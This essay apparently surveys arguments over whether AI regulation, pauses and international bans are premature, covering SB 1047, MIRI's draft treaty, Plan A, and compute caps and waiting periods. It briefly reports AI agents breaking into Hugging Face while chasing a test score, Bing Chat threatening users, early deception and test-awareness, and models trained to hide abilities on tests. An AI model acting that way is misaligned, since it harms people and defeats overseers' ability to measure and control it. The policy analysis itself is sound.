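Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that the debate about existential risk was very premature until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI laboratory Google Brain, said in 2015 that he didn't worry about killer robots for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Neither seems to have changed his mind much. LeCun left Meta to found a company that works on a different kind of AI, because he thinks language models will not reach human-level intelligence. Ng still called AGI overhyped in 2025.

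LeCun may be right that AI systems learn about the physical world more slowly than cats do, but they could still be good at AI research, which is what an intelligence explosion requires. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need to learn about the physical world as quickly as a cat either.

John McGinnis had a different reason for doubt. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), he thought human-level AI quite plausible and expected computer hardware to match the brain's capacity between 2025 and 2030. But he called the fear of uncontrollable machines overblown because he thought it assumed that intelligent machines would share human malevolence. The argument for precaution does not depend on that assumption. Bostrom's point about the off switch applies to a system with almost any goal, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack seem to have been trying to do well in a test.

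Some of the evidence that LeCun and Ng found lacking has since appeared. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a yearly assessment to which about 100 experts contribute. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he says that several concerns "were only theoretical until this year", and the article names early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of being tested. These signs are evidence that AI systems can fail in the ways people feared, but much weaker evidence that an intelligence explosion will happen or that it would end badly. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, finds empirical support for the claim that companies are rapidly automating AI research, but says that much less is known about how far this will speed up AI and what risks it will bring.

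### Are the right rules unknown?

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. According to thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the bill would have required a developer that spent $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow safety protocols. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, but wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, so it would cover harmless uses of large models and miss small, specialised ones that might be just as dangerous. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities are developing.

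Newsom also wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols, which was the bill's main requirement. thezvi found the two positions hard to reconcile. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, replied in a California State Senate press release that companies' voluntary commitments are unenforceable and rarely work out well for the public.

Newsom's objection to a cost threshold would be stronger during an intelligence explosion. If software improvements make training ten times as efficient, a model that would have cost $100 million to train costs $10 million, and the rule no longer covers it. But this is a much better argument for letting a regulator revise the threshold than for having no rule.

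Ng opposed SB 1047 because he thought governments should regulate applications instead of the underlying technology. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The comparison works for most uses of AI, but a company that uses a model to build its successor hasn't sold an application to anyone, so a law that regulates only applications could easily fail to cover it.

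After the veto, Newsom asked the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others for the analysis he wanted, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li, who had criticised the bill, co-led the resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025). On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. So by then Newsom no longer thought it too early for disclosure rules, though SB 53 doesn't limit what companies may build.

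### Would early rules stick?

LeCun also accused leading AI companies of using safety as an argument for rules that would keep competitors out. An article from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, similarly warns that excessive regulation could entrench today's largest companies. It describes OpenAI and Anthropic as start-ups challenging Google, but both have since become giants, which suggests that the leaders can change quickly when rules don't protect them.

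Bad rules can also last a long time. *Radical Optionality* warns that regulations are harder to change than people expect. It gives the example of a 1992 American law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. In a more serious example, it argues that excessive rules made nuclear power too expensive, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution as a result.

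Technologies become entrenched too. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma now named after him. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

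The International AI Safety Report describes a similar choice, called the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may choose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave people unprotected. Collingridge was thinking of technologies that spread over decades, which gave people time to see the harm even if they could no longer easily prevent it. In an intelligence explosion, clear evidence might appear only months before the danger.

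Collingridge recommended decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply. This advice applies to rules as well as technologies, and it matters a great deal in deciding whether to wait.

### Waiting for a warning

Suppose that acting now costs 2 units, and that an intelligence explosion has a probability of 0.1 and would do 100 units of harm, all of which timely action would prevent. Acting now loses 2. Never acting loses 10 on average. A government could also wait for a warning and pay the 2 only if it comes. Assume there are no false alarms, and let q be the chance that the warning comes in time if an explosion is on its way. The average loss from waiting is then

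0.1 × [2q + 100(1 − q)] = 10 − 9.8q

This is less than 2 only if q is above 8/9.8, or about 0.82, so waiting is better only if the government can be more than 82% confident of a timely warning.

The figures are invented, but changing them shows which complaints about prematurity make the most difference:

| Change to the example | Waiting is better if the chance of a timely warning is above |
| --- | --- |
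| No change | 82% |
| The probability of an explosion is 5% | 61% |
| The probability of an explosion is 30% | 95% |
| Acting costs 5, now or later | 53% |
| Rules written now have only a 50% chance of working, but rules written after a warning always work | 31% |
| The same, but people can replace a failed early rule after a warning, at a cost of 2 | 61% |

Halving the probability of an explosion strengthens the case for waiting less than most sceptics might expect. Uncertainty about which rules will work strengthens it much more, but only if people can't change the first rules they write. If they can replace a bad rule after a warning, the confidence required to justify waiting rises from 31% to 61%. Newsom's complaint is therefore strongest when combined with the fear of entrenchment, and a government can weaken both by giving its rules an expiry date.

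False alarms would make waiting slightly less attractive. If the alarm went off in a fifth of the cases where no explosion was coming, the average loss from waiting would rise by 0.36 units and the 82% would rise to 85%.

### How far AI gets while a law passes

A warning comes in time only if the government can still act on it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of politics to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

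One measure of AI progress is METR's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that it doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double six times, a 64-fold increase, in the two years a law might take to pass. If the systems could do one-hour tasks when legislators began, they could do 64-hour tasks, or more than a week and a half of full-time work, by the time the law passed. Over 40 months, the time the EU's AI Act took, the horizon would grow more than 1,000-fold.

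The 64-hour figure is sensitive to the doubling time. IFP uses seven months, which gives a factor of about 11 over two years. METR's tasks come mostly from software and have clear measures of success, which much real work lacks. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so 64 hours would be well beyond what it can reliably measure. A system that succeeds half the time may still be useless for work in which a single mistake has serious consequences.

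Six doublings would make a system's time horizon 64 times as long, but wouldn't necessarily make the system 64 times as dangerous. It might become dangerous after one more doubling, or remain fairly harmless after six. But the calculation shows that legislators shouldn't write a law around the abilities of today's systems. A duty to report serious incidents would still make sense after six doublings, whereas a list of dangerous skills would probably be out of date.

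### Who produces the evidence?

Five days before Newsom's veto, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), which argued that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence for the risks. They recommended studying marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also wanted early-warning systems, more transparency and a blueprint matching possible conditions to policy responses. Transformer, an AI politics publication, noted that many people calling for evidence-based policy at the time opposed SB 1047. It took them to mean that laws should ignore catastrophic risks until people know more.

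Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that demanding too much evidence before regulating can prevent people from gathering that evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, although other researchers could have learned from one. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Companies may therefore never record a problem unless they are required to.

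Casper and colleagues also point out that a good safety record can mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before it exploded during launch. Industries have also used demands for proof to delay regulation. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

The most useful part of their reply distinguishes two types of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to hurry with process rules, which produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 process measures. By their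 count, the United States had only one in place in February 2025, a government institute for studying AI, while the EU had nine in full and five in part.

They consider the drawbacks of process rules practically negligible. That is a little too generous, because paperwork takes up a larger share of a small company's time than a large one's, but a company that can spend $100 million on one model can handle the paperwork. They also fairly criticise five of the 17 researchers for not disclosing their ties to AI companies, though this does not show that the researchers' argument was wrong.

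The two groups were closer than this exchange suggests. Bommasani and colleagues had already said that a registry of capable models might improve transparency, which is hardly a "highly committal" policy. By July 2025 Bommasani and most of his co-authors had moved closer still, writing that policymakers should not remain idle while evidence is scarce. They recommended requiring large AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. They also acknowledged that the tobacco industry had used inconclusive studies to delay action, and this time they listed their company ties. The remaining dispute is over how much evidence governments need before they restrict development itself.

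### Why Amodei changed his mind

The chief executive of Anthropic now supports a slowdown that he once thought premature. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that the idea of pausing or slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause. He judges a slowdown by how developers would use the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so he thinks studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he believes that one or two more years of work on them, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

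Two things convinced him that this work had become urgent. The first is that, he writes, AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems help to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which did little damage, but he worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

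The public evidence for the acceleration was mixed when he wrote. According to IFP, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. METR's November study later supported him, at least for his own company. His forecast about the internet is harder to assess because he gives no calculation for it.

Critics attack Amodei from both sides. He acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of seeking rules that would favour it, and David Sacks suspects the leading companies of the same. Eli Lifland would pause AI research at once and thinks Amodei's proposed slowdown would be far too short.

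There is also a good reply to his verdict on 2023. His test considers mainly alignment research, but legislators and regulators could have used the time as well. He writes that more time for public deliberation is "surely a good thing", which was just as true three years earlier. The models of 2023 were also somewhat informative, since Bing Chat had threatened its users the month before the open letter. Amodei is probably right that a year of alignment research is worth more now than it was then, but governments that had started preparing in 2023 would still have been better prepared in 2026.

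He has also changed his mind about whether a slowdown is possible. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", partly because authoritarian countries would keep going. Nothing that happened over the summer removed this difficulty. He now thinks companies in democratic countries could coordinate a limited slowdown without giving up the American lead, but his two reasons for urgency are not evidence that this would work.

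### Preparing to regulate

A government that is unsure whether to act can pay to improve its chances of a timely warning. In the earlier example, if this chance is 50%, waiting loses 5.1 units on average. If the government can raise the chance to 90% by spending 0.3 units on monitoring and preparation, its average loss, including that spending, falls to about 1.5 units, less than the 2 it would lose by acting now.

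*Radical Optionality* turns this idea into a strategy. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now, but build the institutions, legal powers and sources of information they would need to regulate well later. The strategy is "radical" because it calls for governments to devote almost unlimited money, effort and political capital to this preparation, on the grounds that even a measure with only a 5% chance of helping would be worthwhile.

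This reasoning works for money, but less well for political capital, since a government that uses its influence to pass one law may be unable to pass the next. In his newsletter, Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark agrees with the recommendations but questions the claim that the proposed powers are too weak for governments to abuse. He notes that a sufficiently motivated government can usually find a more forceful version of a power than its drafters imagined. There is also a democratic objection, which is that letting agencies change rules quickly may let them skip the public comment period.

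Much of the information that governments need exists only inside AI companies, because they use their newest systems for their own research before anyone else sees them. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting laws either don't cover this internal use adequately or don't specify what companies must measure. They suggest requiring companies to tell governments and independent auditors:

- what fraction of research contributions comes from AI systems;
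- how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient;
- how they divide research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for automated researchers;
- who oversees the AI systems that do research, and what incidents have occurred.

The spending figures would help economists estimate r, the returns to research effort. LawAI (2026) argues that voluntary reporting has proved insufficient and that governments need mandatory incident reporting and the power to investigate serious cases.

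Reports are of little use unless somebody acts on them. An if-then commitment settles in advance what will happen if a measurement passes a set level. For example, a government might decide that if a model can carry out a cyberattack on a power grid, its developer must keep it off the open internet. People who disagree about when or whether AI will become dangerous can still agree on such a rule, because someone who expects the condition never to be met loses very little by accepting it.

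Choosing the condition is difficult. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, AI progress reaches twice its starting speed about nine and a half months after full automation, five times after about 15 months and ten times after about 17. A rule that took effect at double speed would leave more than seven months before the tenfold mark, but one at five times would leave less than two. METR needed about eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data to estimate the company's acceleration. If measuring took that long in the example, progress would reach ten times its starting speed before anyone had confirmed that it had reached five.

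An early trigger, though, is open to dispute because measurements are imprecise. METR's estimate for Anthropic had such a wide margin of error that a company in the same position could argue it had not reached double speed. Governments could reduce this problem by starting with a mild response, such as an extra inspection, and keeping restrictions for when the evidence is clearer.

IFP proposes an if-then version of pacing. Officials would identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from that research to safety and resilience, or to spreading existing AI. Progress could still be much faster than today. IFP leaves the thresholds to be worked out later, though setting them is the hardest part.

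### How low-regret are IFP's proposals?

IFP also makes 23 proposals for the United States to adopt in the near term. Clark, in *Import AI 468*, calls them "low-regret", meaning worth adopting whether or not an intelligence explosion comes. He compares today's AI industry to a car with an accelerator but no brake, and thinks proposals like these would add some of the missing controls. IFP selected measures by five criteria. Each measure should target only development that could do serious and irreversible harm, and should not slow the spread of existing AI. It should cost little or bring clear benefits even if the risks prove unlikely. It should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

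The proposed law on transparency about automated AI research does well by these standards. If no intelligence explosion happens, companies will have done some unnecessary paperwork, but incident reports and protection for whistleblowers would still help with ordinary failures. The main danger is that published details could help other developers go faster, which is why Anthropic redacted so much of METR's study. Congress could avoid this by having companies send the sensitive figures to the government confidentially.

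IFP also wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year. This may be the easiest of the 23 proposals to defend. OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing power for research, as estimated by Epoch AI, would fund the centre for almost 60 years. The government needs people who can test models for dangerous skills even if AI progress stays at its present speed. The money would be wasted only if the centre could not hire good staff or get access to the models.

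Several proposals concern verification technology, which would let outsiders check what a data centre is doing without seeing a company's secrets. IFP suggests prizes, research programmes and a fully verifiable data centre. If no country ever agrees to limit AI research, much of this work will go unused, though parts of it could help protect models from theft. But governments that wanted an agreement during an explosion would not have time to develop the technology then. Building it too early would cost a modest amount of public money, so the proposal is low-regret for a government that thinks it might ever want such an agreement.

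IFP's proposals to secure enough electricity for AI and make it easier to build data centres would provide cheap power and plentiful computing, which would be useful even if no explosion comes. But a shortage of computing power is among the few things that might slow an explosion, and these measures would reduce that shortage. IFP includes them because it wants to extend the American lead and so give the country more time to manage the risks. A longer lead helps only if the leading companies use it to slow down, and neither proposal requires this. None of IFP's five criteria covers whether a measure would make an explosion faster. Congress could make the two proposals much safer by limiting how much of the new computing power companies may use for automated AI research.

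## Stopping development by agreement

Better monitoring would help governments stop companies from building superintelligence, but monitoring alone doesn't stop anyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop them. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Their draft turns the ban that the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for into detailed rules.

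They want the United States and China to sign first, because one country can't achieve much alone. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### What the draft forbids

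Countries that signed would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce such a system, so the practical limits concern computing power. They count the basic calculations (floating-point operations) that chips perform during training. The last column below shows how long 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need at full speed:

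| Calculations used in training | Rule | Time on 16 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Inspectors must approve and may monitor the run | A week to two years |
| Over 10^24 | Banned | Over two years |
| Over 10^23, to retrain an existing model | Banned | Over ten weeks |

Anyone could keep up to 16 chips (about $500,000 worth at 2025 prices) without inspection. Owners of larger clusters would have 120 days to move them into declared facilities.

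The ban's limit is well below the frontier. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that by 2025 about 30 models had used more than ten times the limit. People could keep using these models, and researchers could still develop AI for narrow purposes such as medical diagnosis.

A limit on computing power alone would not stay effective for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the calculations needed for a given capability to a third every year. After two years of such progress, 16 chips could complete in 81 days the training that takes them two years today. After four years, they would need only nine days. The draft would therefore also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips.

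The draft agreement's main gap is that it limits how people train AI but hardly limits how they use it. Scher and colleagues concede that once existing models can do much of AI research, governments would have to control their use too, which requires more intrusive measures. They hoped for a halt before then, but Anthropic's figures on automated research suggest that little time is left. Under the draft, AI systems could keep running on the same chips, and inspectors would have to distinguish a system inventing a forbidden training method from one writing ordinary software.

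### Who would enforce it

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would decide unanimously. A technical body would track chips and keep a list of permitted training methods. Its director could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site for any training run in the middle band and approve it in writing.

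A government accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could order an inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. If it found a breach, it could demand extra monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows cyberattacks and military strikes on the facilities involved.

The unanimity rule is a serious weakness because it would let the United States or China veto an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries gather their own intelligence, and by letting any member act on "credible evidence", with the council reviewing the action afterwards. In practice, each of the two countries that matter most would comply mainly for fear of what the other might do.

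A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first. The other members could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence.

### What inspectors could check

Chips are the easiest thing to check, because frontier AI needs thousands of them and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists computing power among the most promising things to verify. Inspectors could compare factory and sales records with the chips they find in data centres, and use electricity consumption to look for hidden sites.

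It's harder to find out what a chip is doing. Training a large model requires chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, so inspectors could limit the speed of the connections between them. This would hamper large training runs while leaving many ordinary uses possible. But companies also train models by having them attempt tasks over and over, and most of that work looks like ordinary use.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would put monitoring hardware in data centres and add a jointly verified centre, where each side could check the other's work without seeing its secrets. Some other activities would probably be harder to verify, according to the report.

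Research that needs few chips is probably the hardest of these. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 AI researchers, of whom perhaps only hundreds are essential. Governments could interview these researchers and offer asylum to whistleblowers, which might expose a large secret project. But a few people trying a completely different approach on ordinary computers could easily escape notice.

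### Plan A and a one-month convention

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends slowing AI development rather than stopping it permanently. It uses a story to describe Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

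In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* (2026), the two governments would take joint control of the chip supply and move existing chips into data centres that both could audit. All new training would stop while they negotiated. Companies would then resume training under a shared capability limit and would have to reveal their algorithms. The governments would raise the limit together until the mid-2030s, when AI matched the most brilliant people. They would hold it there while these systems, confined to guarded data centres, worked on how to make superintelligence safe.

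The authors call a complete stop Plan S. They would prefer it to Plan A if the agreement seemed stable and more capable AI would either add little to safety research or be too dangerous. They chose Plan A because they expect treaties to break down. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, points out in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades and the nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. He argues that the two countries should therefore finish the safety work while their own agreement lasts.

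But a breakdown could also be worse under Plan A. If the deal collapsed in 2036, both countries would have far more capable AI and many more data centres than today, a dangerous overhang. Plan A would address this by building China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, on the expectation that each country would destroy its own chips rather than let the other seize them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan lacks a procedure for settling disputes before either country reaches that point.

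*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance of a great future at 95% if governments carry out Plan A well for ten years, 50% if they simply cap computing power without exempting safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. These are personal guesses by someone who helped write the plan. Still, on these numbers, replacing a simple cap with a well-run Plan A improves the chance by 45 percentage points, more than the 30 points gained by introducing the cap in the first place.

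In *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, MacAskill (2026) proposes a much shorter stop. Governments would agree in advance on signs that an intelligence explosion was starting, and an expert panel would decide when it had started. The United States would then pause frontier development for a month and hold a convention to draft treaties on AI, new weapons, resources in space and the rights of AI systems. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

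| | MIRI's draft | Plan A | MacAskill's convention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When it starts | As soon as countries will sign | Before an intelligence explosion | When experts declare that one is starting |
| What stops | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | All new training at first, then anything above a rising limit | Frontier development |
| How long it lasts | Possibly decades | Until about 2040 | One month, unless extended |

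A month is very little time for diplomacy. Scher and colleagues report that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated START on and off for nine years. MacAskill hopes governments would do much of the drafting beforehand, as often happens with constitutions, and could extend the pause. He also admits the plan works only if the leading country is more than a month ahead. His proposal is easier to accept than a long halt, but it would mainly give governments time to choose a policy.

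### Would competition make a ban futile?

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that progress would continue even if every government feared the result. He wrote that advances in automation bring such large economic and military advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

States have often given up technologies they could do without. They banned blinding laser weapons before armies depended on them, and phased out most chemicals that destroy the ozone layer as industry developed substitutes. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. These examples are only weak evidence against Vinge, because the states gave up little advantage.

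Nuclear weapons are a better test. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan built theirs without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. Most other countries have held back despite the bomb's military value.

Other cases support Vinge. In 1899 governments banned dropping explosives from balloons or similar craft for five years. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, France and Germany declined to sign, and both sides bombed cities in the First World War. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons and secretly built a huge programme to make them. MIRI's draft includes many inspections and that convention had none, but the Soviet case shows that a government may sign a ban to get ahead of those who obey it.

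Vinge's argument is therefore strongest when a technology gives a big advantage and a rival can develop it in secret. Frontier AI is harder to hide than germs, at least while it needs thousands of chips, and it offers an advantage only if someone can control it. Leaders who believe that superintelligence would kill them too have no reason to cheat, but a leader who trusts his own scientists to control it has a strong reason. The treaty thus depends on both governments holding similar views of the danger.

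A ban can delay development even if it eventually fails. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the great powers scrap dozens of warships, and it lasted until the end of 1936, after Japan had decided to leave. A fourteen-year delay in developing advanced AI would give researchers a long time to work on safety. However, a permanent ban would go further than any precedent that Sotala and Yampolskiy knew of.

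### Hidden chips

The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, but the number of missing chips matters more than their share. If the world had 10 million chips as powerful as an H100 and a country hid 1.5% of them, it would have 150,000. If it could link them all together and run them at full speed, they would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 calculations in less than two hours.

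Under Plan A, the supervised data centres would have about 66 times as much computing power as the hidden project, and could keep improving their AI. Plan A calculates that the hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Under a complete halt, the same project could overtake everyone else, because nobody else would be improving their AI. Scher and colleagues accept that world leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

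### Abuse of enforcement

Powers to track researchers and bomb data centres could do harm. The draft treaty forbids using an attack as a pretext for conquest or for changing a country's government, and requires the attacker to explain itself publicly. But a state can be wrong about evidence it considers credible. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly because of weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. A similar mistake about a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could cause the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

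Scher and colleagues reply that continuing as now could be worse for freedom. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might gain unmatched power. This is a good reason to accept some supervision of AI companies, but it doesn't justify every power in the draft. Governments could adopt the inspections and sanctions without approving military strikes in advance. They would lose some deterrence, though states that felt seriously threatened might attack anyway.

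### A halt without an end date

The draft agreement would last indefinitely. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had solved alignment problems reliably for years, experts agreed on methods for superintelligence, and a cautious, internationally monitored project existed to build it. These conditions are imprecise. The unanimity rule would also let either country keep the ban in force, perhaps because it expected to lose a race to build superintelligence once the ban ended.

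A fixed end date would encourage companies to build up an overhang, but a halt of decades could cause more deaths than it prevented, if only people alive today count. By the earlier break-even calculation, the longest worthwhile delay could be as short as 13 years if the risk of catastrophe is 10%. It is longer if the risk is higher, as MIRI believes. Medical AI developed during the halt would also prevent some of the deaths caused by the delay. The draft requires a review every three years, which governments could use to set measurable conditions for continuing.

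### What governments have done so far

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a worried American president could not simply carry out Plan A. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, courts can block seizures of property, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. These constraints apply to MIRI's draft too.

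Halting one finished model is a much smaller task than stopping development, and a government that can do it cannot necessarily stop work on the next model. The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 concerned a single product from a known developer. According to the news site 9to5Mac, Anthropic released an upgraded version, Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September.

MIRI doesn't expect the United States and China to sign its draft straight away. It suggests they begin by promising not to use AI to attack vital infrastructure and by tracking their own chips. They would then set up secure channels between officials and warn each other of major training runs, before negotiating limits that inspectors could check.

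The United States and China have taken a few of the easier steps. Reuters reported that after the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". MIRI has also collected Chinese statements since 2017 that express willingness to work on global AI governance. But this willingness to talk doesn't show that either country would agree to stop development, and Trump rejected any significant slowdown in the month of the summit.

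## Slowing the pace of AI research

A government can slow its own AI companies without waiting for a treaty and without stopping them. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try this soon, but complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. The proposals so far would limit different things: the chips that companies use for AI research, the models that help with that research, how capable new models become, or how much danger a company creates.

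### Caps on computing power

A compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that can go into making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that spends 64% of its computing power on capability research and 19% on serving customers. A cap might reduce the research share to about 19%, and the company could then raise the customer share to 51%. The chips would still earn money, so a cap would cost the company much less than switching them off.

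To check compliance with the cap, the company would log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, how long it ran, and which model and data it used. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs, and an independent auditor would verify the totals. Any job that made models more capable would count towards the cap, even if it also improved safety.

A company could evade the cap by hiding chips or mislabelling jobs. It could also use work done outside the cap to improve its next model, by paying another company to produce training data or by training on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* therefore proposes banning companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data. In the version it describes, companies would use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving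 at most 5% for capability research.

Companies would have a reason to pass off capability research as safety research, so the AI Futures Project would make them publish the results of all work done in the safety share, and most of the code. A company that did capability research there would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. This is cleverer than asking an official to judge what each project is for, but researchers might avoid testing the company's newest methods, because publication would give those methods away. Their safety work would then be less relevant to the newest models. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it if the system worked.

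Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), the fuller version on the proposal's website, concedes that a company determined to cheat could get past the basic checks. It argues that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company capped at 15% could use about 21% without being caught.

A percentage cap also allows more research computing as a company buys more chips. Going from 64% to 15% leaves the company with a little under a quarter of its old research computing. If its total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, its research computing would return to the old amount after about 19 months. A cap on the absolute amount avoids this. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests allowing either no computing power for AI research or 10% of what companies use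 at the end of 2026.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period is a set time during which a company may not use a new, more capable model to improve its successors. The proposed lengths range from two weeks to nine months. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) also describes a "freeze", under which companies could never use models above a chosen capability level for AI research.

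A waiting period restrains a company little while progress is ordinary and most during an intelligence explosion. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, software quality takes 4.5 months to double at first and about two weeks by the end. A three-month-old model is two thirds of a doubling behind the newest one at the start, but would be six doublings behind at the end. Under the rule, progress would never become that fast, because researchers would have to work with the older models. The AI Futures Project points out that people who don't expect an explosion can accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect.

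Waiting periods might also let customers use a model before its developer's research department does, which would give outsiders a chance to find its faults. They would also delay when a model capable of sabotaging AI research could start work on its own successor.

Auditors can easily check when a model finished training. Deciding which of its uses count as AI research is harder, especially if the rule exempts safety work. If the rule covers only models much more capable than the last one, a company could avoid it by releasing many slightly better models. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the best one available when the waiting period began.

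### Limits on capability and the perplexity proposal

Regulators could also limit how much a company's models may improve in a given period, whatever methods it uses. The AI Futures Project suggests measuring capability with a general index of test results that includes some private tests. A company might train its model to do badly on these tests. Auditors could search the company's records for signs of such training. They could also retrain the model on the tested tasks, which would probably reveal the hidden ability.

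OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a different measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token. If it gave the N tokens that actually occurred in a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

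log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N

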